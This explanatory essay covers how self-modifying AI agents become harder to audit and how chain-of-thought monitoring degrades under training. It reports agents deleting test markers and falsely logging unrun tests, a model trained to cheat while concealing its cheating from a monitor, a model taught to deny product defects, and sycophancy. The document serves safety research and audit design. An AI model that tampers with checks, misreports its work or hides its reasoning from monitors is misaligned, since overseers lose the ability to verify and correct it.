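# Self-modifying AI systems: why they can become harder to audit, and how baselines, constraints and rollback might contain the problem

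## How an AI system changes itself and what an audit must establish

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to itself or to the version that replaces it. Most such systems today are agents, in which a program passes information to a language model, carries out the actions the model chooses, and repeats this until the task is finished. The harness is everything around the model, including the standing instructions (the prompt), the stored memory, the software tools the model can call, and the code that connects them. Because the harness is ordinary text and code, an agent that can edit files can edit its own harness. Some systems also retrain the model, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

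Theorists discussed machines of this kind decades before anyone could build one, but the practical work is recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that take part in their own improvement, and 74% of those papers dated from 2026. AI companies have also begun using the models they build to do parts of their own research.

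People usually oversee an AI system by approving a particular version after reading its instructions, testing it and reviewing its behavior in trials. A self-modifying system then becomes a different version, possibly many times. An audit is independent of the process that makes these changes, and examines what changed, why the change was kept and how the system behaves now.

### One turn of the improvement loop

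An imaginary airline has a customer-service agent that can look up, change and cancel bookings. A customer with a return ticket writes that she can't make Thursday's flight. She wants a later one. The agent cancels the whole booking, and the logs show several similar cases that month.

Suppose the airline has set up the agent to learn from its mistakes. The preprint survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation. Splitting evaluation into a score and a decision helps, because either can go wrong on its own.

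The loop starts with the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes. It reads the logs and finds that wrong cancellations tend to follow vague requests. This diagnosis is a judgement, because the same logs would also support the diagnosis that the cancellation tool has no option for a single leg, which would lead to a different repair. The improver then drafts a new line for the prompt, "confirm before any cancellation". The agent talking to customers has not changed yet.

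The judge, which can be a program, another model or a person, then puts the version in use (the incumbent) and the version with the new line through the same simulated conversations. These should be held-out tasks, meaning tasks that were not used to diagnose the problem or choose the repair. For example, the incumbent might wrongly cancel 12 bookings in 400 conversations and the new version 3, while the average conversation grows by one message. An acceptance gate, the rule that turns scores into a decision, might accept the change if wrong cancellations fall and the share of customers who get what they asked for does not.

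Once the line is accepted, it is added to the stored prompt, and every later conversation begins with it. Successors, the later versions that build on this one, inherit it. The new line also shapes the logs that the improver will read in the next loop. Vague requests now lead to a question instead of a wrong cancellation, so a diagnosis based on wrong cancellations will no longer detect these requests. Pu and colleagues similarly observe that when a coding agent adds "run the tests first" to its own instructions, the retained line can alter the experience from which the agent later learns.

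How much of this a person sees depends on how the system is supervised. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. A human in the loop reviews each change. A human on the loop audits outcomes and controls release, while the scoring runs automatically. A closed loop has no human review. Nearly everything in their collection has a human on the loop. At the airline, that would be a supervisor who looks at the monthly figures and may never have read the new line.

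### Which changes last

The agent could have dealt with the original complaint by apologising and reinstating the booking, but that would have corrected one answer without changing the agent. A reminder that applies to a single conversation also leaves the agent unchanged. Pu and colleagues treat such a reminder as a temporary adjustment, and count the instruction as a revision only once the system retains it.

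Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, similarly distinguish between two kinds of methods that improve a model after its release. Some change the system's state, such as its prompts, memory or weights. Others spend more computation on a question, for instance by sampling many answers and taking the most common one, and typically leave the system unchanged. These methods can still lead to lasting changes if the system then trains on the most common answer. Similarly, the airline's agent changes its own state if it saves the exchange about the reinstated booking to memory as an example for later cases.

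Even changes of state differ in how long they last. In Chen and colleagues' ordering, weight updates made during use last for a session, while changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely, so a one-line edit to a prompt can outlast some retraining.

| Part that changes | What the change might be at the airline |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The line "confirm before any cancellation" |
| Memory | A saved note that "can't make it" usually means the customer wants a later flight |
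| Tools | A new function that cancels one leg of a return ticket |
| Harness code | A check that blocks the cancellation function until the customer has typed "yes" |
| Weights | Retraining on conversations in which the agent asked first |
| Improver | A new procedure for choosing which complaints to study |
| Judge | A scoring rule that no longer counts a cancelled and reinstated booking as an error |

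The change in the last row is somewhat suspect because it would raise the agent's score without customers noticing any difference. Pu and colleagues classify a component by its function, so two sentences in one prompt file can belong to different rows if one tells the agent how to treat customers and the other tells it which conversations to learn from. An auditor who sorts changes by filename would record changes to both as prompt edits. Changes can also happen between scheduled updates. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a software-repair agent that revises its own tools while it is working.

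### When the improver changes too

In ordinary self-improvement the agent changes and the machinery that improves it stays put. In recursive self-improvement the machinery changes as well. Pu and colleagues make this precise with three quantities. The policy $h$ is the agent as customers meet it, with its model, prompt, memory and tools. The inductive bias $B$ is the set of choices that govern how the agent learns, such as which conversations it learns from. The update function $\mathcal{U}$ is the procedure that revises $B$. If a prime marks what a component has become by the end of a cycle, one cycle runs

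$$h' = \mathcal{A}_B(h, E)$$

$$(B', \mathcal{U}') = \mathcal{U}(B, h', F)$$

where $\mathcal{A}_B$ is the learning process under the current choices, $E$ is new experience, and $F$ is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. The first equation is ordinary learning. In the second, the procedure $\mathcal{U}$ produces its own replacement, $\mathcal{U}'$, which does the revising in the next cycle.

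The confirmation line changes $h$. A rule that makes the agent learn more from complaints about cancellations changes $B$. If the airline's system has been adjusting that rule by counting complaints, and it switches to trying several rules and comparing the resulting agents, it changes $\mathcal{U}$. Pu and colleagues call a system recursive only if it revises $\mathcal{U}$ and then reuses the revised version. Promptbreeder, a 2023 system that evolves both its prompts and the instructions for mutating them, fails this strict test because the procedure that revises those instructions is fixed.

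Chen and colleagues use a different distinction, based on whether a fixed, external evaluator still defines "better". If one does, the improvement is bounded. If the system can also alter the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside anchor, it is open-ended. The two definitions can classify a system differently if it rewrites its improver while an outside test still grades the results. An auditor needs to know both that the improver changes and that the test is fixed. The fixed test keeps scores comparable across versions, but the new improver may propose kinds of change that nobody had in mind when they wrote the test.

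### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a population of coding agents that edit their own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that would rewrite itself only after proving the rewrite beneficial. Their system relies on test results instead of proof.

It begins with one simple agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. Each round goes as follows.

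1. The program picks a parent from an archive of past agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test performance and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own codebase, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on coding problems, starting with 10 tasks and moving to larger sets if the child does well.
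5. The child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

Unlike the airline's gate, this one doesn't require a child to beat its parent, or anything else, to survive, because a mediocre agent may contain an idea that helps several generations later. The ancestry of the best agent on one benchmark includes two changes that lowered the score. A child must still be able to edit code, and in the main run on that benchmark, only 51.3% of the new agents had basic code-editing ability.

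In 80 rounds, the agents gained finer-grained editing tools and began to make several attempts, choose among them, and keep a record of what they had tried before. The table gives the published scores, including those of the comparison variants, as percentages of tasks solved. SWE-bench Verified contains repair tasks from real Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages.

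| Version | SWE-bench Verified (subset) | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, always edit the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |

The SWE-bench runs used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a 2024 model, so these scores are a poor guide to what coding agents can do now. The comparisons within the experiments remain more useful. Of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, the system could get 19 with an improver that never changed, and letting the improved agents do the editing added the other 11. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, which was noticeably lower than the best agent's score on the 50 tasks that had guided the search.

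Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished harness with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, the same model scored 35.6% with the starting agent and 36.8% with the evolved one. They interpret both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot gain seems too small to support that. It suggests that the value of a harness change can depend heavily on the underlying model.

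Their design assumes that an agent which scores better on coding tasks is also better at improving itself, since both consist of writing code. But a later paper, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, reports a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement, and estimates that potential from the scores of the agent's descendants. A good score when an agent is accepted is therefore weak evidence about its successors.

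The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its model's weights, the upkeep of its archive, the choice of parents, or the hand-written step that turns test logs into an instruction for the next edit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make that last step editable by combining the agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes changes into one program, all of which the system may edit. In their main experiments, they kept the choice of parents and the evaluation fixed, and they say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

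### What an audit has to establish

Transparency means that the relevant facts about a system, including its data, design, changes and limitations, are open to inspection. Interpretability means that a person can understand the system's outputs and the processes that produce them. Both definitions roughly follow Pu and colleagues. Auditability means that someone outside the improvement loop can check claims about the system against evidence that the loop does not control. The airline could be transparent about its agent's prompt by publishing every edit, yet nobody might understand why the model sometimes ignores the confirmation line. Publishing the edits also doesn't make the agent auditable if the agent writes the change log and can leave entries out.

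An audit of a self-modifying system must establish what changed, why the change was accepted, and whether the earlier evidence still describes the running system.

An audit must check every row of the earlier table for changes, because a model can behave differently once its memory or skill library has drifted, even if its weights are untouched. It must also establish what actually went live, since Pu and colleagues warn that the system in operation can differ from the configuration that reviewers approved. The Darwin Gödel Machine does well here because its archive stores each agent's code and lineage. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by the system's co-developer Sakana AI, reports that this record exposed agents that had deleted the markers a test used to detect made-up tool results.

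To establish why a change was accepted, an auditor needs the tasks, the scores, the judge and the rule in force at the time, and must be able to trust that the tests were run. Sakana AI describes a case in which an agent wrote a log showing that its code had passed unit tests, although it had never run them. The log then entered the agent's context, and in later steps the agent treated the changes as tested. An auditor who relied on that log would have reached the same wrong conclusion.

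Whether old evidence still holds is the hardest of these to settle, because the answer can change while the item being examined stays the same. Suppose that three months after the confirmation line was added to its prompt, the airline's agent builds itself a rebooking tool that cancels the old ticket and issues a new one in a single step. The prompt still includes "confirm before any cancellation", but the agent doesn't treat a rebooking as a cancellation, so it doesn't ask, and some customers lose fares they can't get back. The old result, 3 wrong cancellations in 400 conversations, is correct, but it comes from a test of the agent before it had this tool. To find the fault, an auditor would have to notice that the agent built the tool after the test, and rerun the test with requests to change a flight.

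## Why accumulated self-changes are harder to audit

The rebooking fault came from two changes, and anyone could have read both in a minute. After a year of running its improvement loop, the same agent might have made hundreds of changes to itself. A common argument is that such a system becomes harder to audit as these changes accumulate.

Pu and colleagues give the most careful version of the argument. They argue that updates can invalidate earlier explanations and checks, and that once the system also revises how it makes updates, the procedures for reviewing and authorising them may stop working as intended. The auditors' association ISACA makes a looser version of the argument in a blog post about "code drift", in which small deviations add up until nobody can recognise the original system. The post includes no measurements of such drift and gives no source for its opening story, about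 an OpenAI system that unexpectedly altered its own runtime. Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* adds the concern that progress could become too fast for safety checks to keep up.

As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. An audit result describes the version that the auditor examined. It carries over to a later version only if nothing that bears on the result has changed.
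2. A self-modifying system keeps making changes after the audit, and later versions inherit them.
3. People can examine only so many changes in a week, and the system can produce more.
4. The effect of one change can depend on others, so a verdict on each change doesn't add up to a verdict on the system.
5. The system may write part of the account that reviewers read.

Therefore, as changes accumulate, the same amount of auditing supports fewer claims about the running system.

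Accumulated self-changes increase the work needed to audit a system. An airline that retested everything after every change could still know how its agent behaves, but it would have to do far more testing. Old test results describe old versions of a system almost by definition. How fast changes arrive, how often they interact and who writes the records are empirical questions, and the answers differ between systems.

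### Evidence about an old version

Safety certification has usually avoided the problem by keeping the product unchanged. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after delivery, points out that robot-safety standards assume fixed behavior and offer no clear way to recertify a machine that has changed.

An auditor who retests only the parts that differ can miss problems that arise when an unchanged part is used in a new way. One of the main conclusions of *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) is that stored content can gain authority without changing, so keeping it intact doesn't keep it safe to reuse. The airline's agent has a saved note that "can't make it" usually means the customer wants a later flight. A reviewer might approve the note as a hint for the agent to consider before asking the customer. If the new rebooking tool treats the note as an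 instruction and books a later flight without asking, the note now costs people money, but a comparison of the old and new memory files would show no difference.

*Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the obvious tests would have missed most of the problem. After one kind of self-improvement, the agents looked up more information before acting. They became more useful on legitimate tasks but also encountered more attacker-controlled content. Overall, they were less likely to fall for such content when they encountered it, yet unauthorised changes to financial records rose in all three lineages. An auditor would have seen an improvement by rerunning only the accuracy test, or a small rise in attacks by checking only their overall success rate, which hid larger underlying changes. This was a single audit, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

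Statistical guarantees are fragile for a related reason. A test score supports a prediction only if the test cases resemble future ones and the agent did not help produce them. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) notes that a self-evolving agent breaks the assumption behind most such guarantees, because the policy being revised also produces the data, the evaluator and the range of candidates.

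Some of what an auditor has studied may later disappear. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that in open-source projects, only about 7% of the functions and classes added by AI agents, and 4% of those added by humans, had been removed by the end of the study. The removed code had lasted a median of 3 days if an agent added it and 34 days if a human did.

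### More changes than people can review

The best evidence on review capacity comes from ordinary software development. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before they are merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year, and the company put no limit on their use of AI tools.

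By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| Measure | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
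| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Reviewers kept up their effort. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month and gave about twice as many approvals without comment. But if the shares in the table and the growth in volume start from the same period, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

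He and colleagues treat the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. They see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects never lead to a revert and that the revert rate is a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain.

None of this was self-modification, because people directed the tools and the pull requests changed the company's software, not the models that wrote them. The company was also unusually keen on AI. The study supports the narrower claim that a company under pressure to ship will let AI output exceed what people carefully read. It can't show that unread changes make a system harder to audit later, because nobody in the study attempted an audit.

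In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied the open-source code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Compared with early 2024, before AI tools were common, human reviewers by June 2026 wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests with signs of AI use, and 46% as many on other pull requests. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers may therefore have been writing about as many comments as before, on nearly three times as much code.

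Code review matters most inside AI companies, where the code can be part of the next model. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," though this is one person's remark.

The open-source data are mixed. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although maintainers merged them faster. But some comments on agents' work come from other agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests and found that 61% had no recorded review and that agents had written 72% of the recorded review comments. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a record, so the missing records don't prove that nobody read the changes.

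An auditor doesn't have to read everything, of course. If a fraction $p$ of changes is faulty and the auditor picks $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty change is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Bodkin and colleagues use this kind of calculation to plan interviews in which researchers must explain work they have approved. If the researchers could not explain a quarter of the work, 17 interviews would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. If they could not explain 5% of it, the same chance would require 90 interviews. Sampling therefore suits widespread problems. A random sample of 17 edits from 1,000 would miss a single harmful one more than 98% of the time.

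### Changes that interact

Suppose the airline's loop has kept 50 edits, and a reviewer has read each one alone and approved it. The number of pairs among $n$ edits is

$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

so 50 edits form $50 \times 49 / 2 = 1{,}225$ pairs, and reading the edits singly tests none of them. The next edit adds 50 more pairs. The original 50 also contain 19,600 groups of three. The confirmation line and the rebooking tool are one such pair, since each was sensible alone and the fault arose only when the agent had both.

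The number of possible combinations overstates the problem, because most edits are unrelated, such as a new date format and a rule about refunds. An improvement loop also usually tests each candidate with the earlier edits in place, so it covers any combinations that its tasks trigger. But it would catch the rebooking fault only if some of the simulated customers asked to change a flight. A drop in the score also doesn't identify which combination caused it. To find the cause, Pu and colleagues call for tests that remove components and check how revisions interact, which requires more runs for each suspected combination.

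Interactions between changes can have large effects. *HookEvo* (2026), a preprint, compares three kinds of harness edits: changes to instruction text, separate changes to several components, and joint changes that let the components use each other's information. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, moving from text changes to separate component changes added 6 points, and moving from those to joint changes added another 62. With the joint changes, one component could use another's record of what the agent was carrying to stop the agent from leaving before it had picked up the object. On a database benchmark, the same two steps added 0.7 and 17 points. The system had searched for these helpful interactions, so their size does not indicate how often harmful ones arise by accident.

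On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in which several changes probably combined to cause harm. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. One of the changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

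### The system's own account

Reviewers who are short of time rely on summaries, which the system under review may have written. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a false record of passing unit tests. Pu and colleagues see the same weakness in research agents, which can run an experiment, score it and write the report, leaving the reviewer to assess the agent's own account. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) add in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that a tool an agent makes for itself has no outside audit trail.

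Coding agents already describe their own pull requests. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that these descriptions can misstate what the code does and could mislead reviewers at scale. The available comparisons with human authors are more reassuring. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) measured how closely descriptions matched edits in meaning, and agents and humans scored almost the same (0.94 and 0.93 on one measure). Pham and Ghaleb found agents better than people at describing the individual steps of a change (0.72 against 0.68) but slightly worse at summarising the whole change (0.86 against 0.88), which is the part a hurried reviewer is most likely to read.

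However, such scores mostly measure whether a description and a piece of code are about the same things. "I ran the tests and they passed" and "I did not run the tests" would probably get similar scores. The average score can therefore be high even if an approval depends on an occasional statement that is false.

### The objection from readable edits

When an agent changes a prompt or a program, software can list every changed line in a diff. Ordinary training changes a huge number of weights, and a reader couldn't work out from a list of them what the model now does. Lin and colleagues also point out that text edits are reversible in a way that weight changes are not. In *Self-Harness* (2026), fixed models revised their own harnesses through small edits that people could inspect and undo, and pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. So a system that improves by editing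 its harness could be easier to audit than one that people improve by retraining. A system that retrains itself loses this advantage, and may lose readable reasoning as well.

In the preprint *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) tested how well AI models could detect harmful edits from a diff. They took real changes that self-improving agents had made and had a model plant harmful edits in them. One kind overwrites a computed accuracy with a perfect score. Each harmful edit was matched with a harmless one in the same place with the same apparent purpose. The auditing models received the whole diff and the earlier files. When asked whether a particular passage was harmful, the best auditor was right 90.4% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. When the auditors had to find the harmful lines themselves, the two strongest located 84% and 87%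 of them, with false-positive rates of about 9%.

This is good evidence for the objection, especially since one auditor reached 89.6% on the first task at a total cost of about $3. The practical value of such auditing depends on how common harmful edits are. If 10 edits in 1,000 were harmful, an auditor with the error rates of the strongest models would catch about 9 of them and raise roughly 90 false alarms, each of which someone would have to investigate. On real runs, the same auditor flagged at least one problem in 63% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 74% of Hyperagents' iterations. Real runs have no verified answers, so it is uncertain how many of these flags were false alarms.

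A careful reader could also, in principle, see the planted faults. Other edits are easy to read but still have effects that nobody foresaw. *Harness-R1* (2026) tried Self-Refine, a fixed rule under which a model criticises and revises its own answer. A reviewer would have little reason to object to such a rule, yet it lowered scores on all three benchmarks, by 2.6 points on average.

Even the agent that makes an edit often misjudges it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), a preprint, analysed a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine and found that only 49% of the agents' attempts to edit themselves on SWE-bench produced a working agent. In a comparison run, where the unchanged starting agent made every edit, the figure was 33%. That agent's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, as the code moved further from the original version.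 A human auditor who learned the system from its first version may be in a similar position, although auditing is a different job from editing and these are a few runs of one system.

Auditors can learn more by running the changed agent as well as reading the edit, but the test results may not predict how it will behave later. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), the validation result when an edit was chosen agreed with the result on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. A coin toss would agree half the time if good and bad outcomes were equally common. A diff can therefore show what changed, and often reveals tampering, but it leaves considerable doubt about how the new version will behave.

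### The objection from ordinary retraining

Outdated audit evidence, overloaded reviewers and interactions between changes are problems of fast-changing systems in general, including those that people modify. Whenever a company retrains a model, evidence about the previous version becomes less applicable to the new one. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o came from an update that people planned, tested and released, and the reviewers in He and colleagues' study were struggling with changes that people had requested.

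This seems right, so the case against self-modification in particular has to rest on what differs when the system makes the changes. Auditors can rerun their tests on the date of a human-led release, but some agents alter their tools halfway through a task. Auditors can also question the people who planned a release, but perhaps nobody planned an edit made in a closed loop. The system may also be able to change its judge or its event logs, or to remove a safeguard through a series of edits that each looked acceptable.

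Designers can avoid much of this. The airline could let its agent propose edits all month, install them together as a monthly release, and rerun every test before customers use the new version. Its agent might then be easier to audit than a model whose developers retrain it every week and keep poor notes.

### Measurements and inferences

There is still little direct evidence from self-modifying systems. Researchers have measured how often agents break themselves with their own edits, how security can worsen while accuracy rises, and how many planted faults a model can find in a diff. The figures on review capacity and the accuracy of agents' descriptions come from ordinary software development, so applying them to an improvement loop is an inference.

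The claim that audits get harder as changes accumulate is also an inference. None of these studies gave auditors an early and a late version of the same system, planted the same number of faults in each, and compared what the auditors found in a fixed time. Pu and colleagues propose a related test, in which independent investigators would try to reconstruct failures and breakthroughs from incomplete or merged histories. Varying the quality of those histories would show how much of the difficulty comes from poor records rather than from the changes themselves.

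## Reading a model's reasoning and internals after its weights change

Suppose that instead of editing its agent's prompt, the airline retrains the model on past conversations in which the agent asked before cancelling. Nobody could find the rule "confirm before any cancellation" in a list of the changed weights. A single weight can affect how the model processes almost any message, and its effect depends on the values of many others, so it doesn't correspond to a rule about bookings.

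The list would also be very long. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward, updates only about 5% to 30% of the weights, according to an estimate cited in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). In a model with 7 billion weights, 5% is 350 million weights.

Auditing also depends on how a system stores what it has learned. An auditor can delete a text memory and see whether the agent behaves differently. Some systems keep new learning in an adapter, a separate set of weights that engineers can unload for the same kind of comparison. Once an adapter is merged into the main weights, there is no separate piece to unload, and Pu and colleagues recommend testing any correction in both the merged model and models derived from it.

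An auditor of a retrained model has to study what the new weights do. The model's written reasoning, internal activity and answers all offer evidence, but retraining can make each harder to interpret.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, gives the model working space for problems that take several steps. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can use the chain of thought to predict or detect the behavior of the model that wrote it.

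*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the problem with a prompt $X$, a chain of thought $Z$, an output $O$, and a property $Y$ of the output, such as whether code bypasses its tests. One monitor predicts $Y$ from the prompt alone, and another predicts it from the prompt and the output. The chain of thought is useful if a monitor that reads it predicts $Y$ more accurately than the prompt-only monitor.

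For example, the airline's agent might write, "There's no way to cancel one leg, so I'll cancel the whole booking." A supervisor who read this in time could step in. If the agent wrote only "handle the request" before cancelling the booking, the supervisor would have no warning.

Even detailed reasoning may have little effect on the answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at successive points and let the model continue from each one. On difficult science questions, only about 42% of the chains of reasoning contained a passage that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. A monitor can still find useful clues in the other chains, but shouldn't assume that those chains explain how the model reached its answer.

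### How training makes reasoning less informative

Reasoning models learn largely from the results of their attempts. A typical round of training goes as follows.

1. The model makes several attempts at a task, each with a chain of thought and an answer.
2. A grader scores the answers.
3. The training program adjusts the weights so that the reasoning and answers from high-scoring attempts become more likely.
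4. The next round starts from the new weights.

Training on outcomes does not reward a model for writing explanations that are useful to a supervisor. An explanation tends to survive if it helps the model reach a good answer, but otherwise there is little pressure to preserve it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) contrasts this with earlier training, in which people wrote or rated nearly all the data, and warns that scaling up training on outcomes may remove the incentive to write legibly.

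Developers can make the problem worse by rewarding short reasoning, which is cheaper to run. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, to shorten its reasoning while still answering correctly. Another model gave each chain of thought two ratings from 0 to 4, one for how much of the necessary reasoning it contained and one for how easily a person could understand it. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two.

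| Test questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| Mixed academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

These declines are fairly small, and even the final chains scored well on average. But 200 steps is a short training run, and scores fell on all three sets of questions, though the training used only science questions.

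Penalizing bad reasoning can also teach a model to hide it. If a developer penalizes a model for writing "I'll skip the tests", the model can avoid the penalty by running the tests or by leaving out the sentence. Pu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues as evidence that such penalties can suppress the visible signs of unwanted behavior without eliminating it. Anwar and colleagues produced an extreme example by training a small coding model under pressure from a monitor. The version they selected cheated on 86.3% of its tasks, and a monitor that read its reasoning detected only 1.4% of the cheating. They chose this version because it concealed its failures, so the figures show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

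Grading only a model's answers may not prevent it from obfuscating its reasoning. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes answers look better can also change the reasoning. Pu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Drori and colleagues in which output-only supervision had this effect. Anwar and colleagues report that other 2026 research, by Hadida and colleagues, found that the resulting obfuscation can carry over to tasks not included in training.

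A model can also learn concealment from documents. Anwar and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a customer-support model learned from invented documents to hide product defects, and then learned about a monitor. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning. In conversations about defective products, the trained model denied the defect 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. The setting is contrived, but a self-modifying agent that trains on its own logs might similarly absorb descriptions of how people monitor it.

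An improvement loop could reduce monitorability through selection alone. Suppose it produces 100 candidate versions, 20 of which skip a safety check, and a monitor catches 15 of the 20 from their reasoning. If the acceptance gate rejects those 15, the 5 that still skip the check are the ones whose reasoning didn't reveal it, and later versions may descend from them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* raises a similar concern about developers who use monitors to find and fix faults across a series of training runs. It is still unknown how strong this effect would be in a real improvement loop.

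### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a widely used model, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from adversarial tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a decline in tests that gave the model no such instruction. In these tests, Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. For instance, the testers might add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions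 also generally did worse, while those that read only the actions did better.

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning chains of similar length. But on some health questions, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers while the justification in its reasoning seemed unrelated to the change, even when the reasoning was longer.

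Astra can also complete longer tasks without writing out a chain of thought. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of these tasks may have grown about tenfold. This leaves less for a monitor to read, even if the model has no tendency to hide its reasoning.

OpenAI also measured controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with this much control over its reasoning could also shape it to mislead a monitor, and in the adversarial tests Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when instructed to.

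The causes are uncertain. OpenAI found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and says it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture does not explain the rise in controllability, but it does not extend this claim to the shorter reasoning, so comparing Astra with Sol can't isolate the effect of training. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking looped architectures further.

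Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra may have been flagged less often because it behaved better or because the monitor missed more. Missed cases could explain the whole difference only if the monitor's detection rate for Astra were less than half its rate for Sol. This seems unlikely, since serious cases often involve visible actions such as deleting data, but weaker detection could explain some of the apparent improvement.

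### Training reasoning to be informative

Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should train for monitorability directly. Their method rewards reasoning that helps predict the particular output that follows it. For one prompt, the model produces $n$ chains of thought, each followed by an output. Take the output that followed chain $i$, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the model would give this same output after chain $k$. The reward for chain $i$ is

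$$r_i = \frac{1}{L}\,\log\frac{p_i}{(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n)/n}$$

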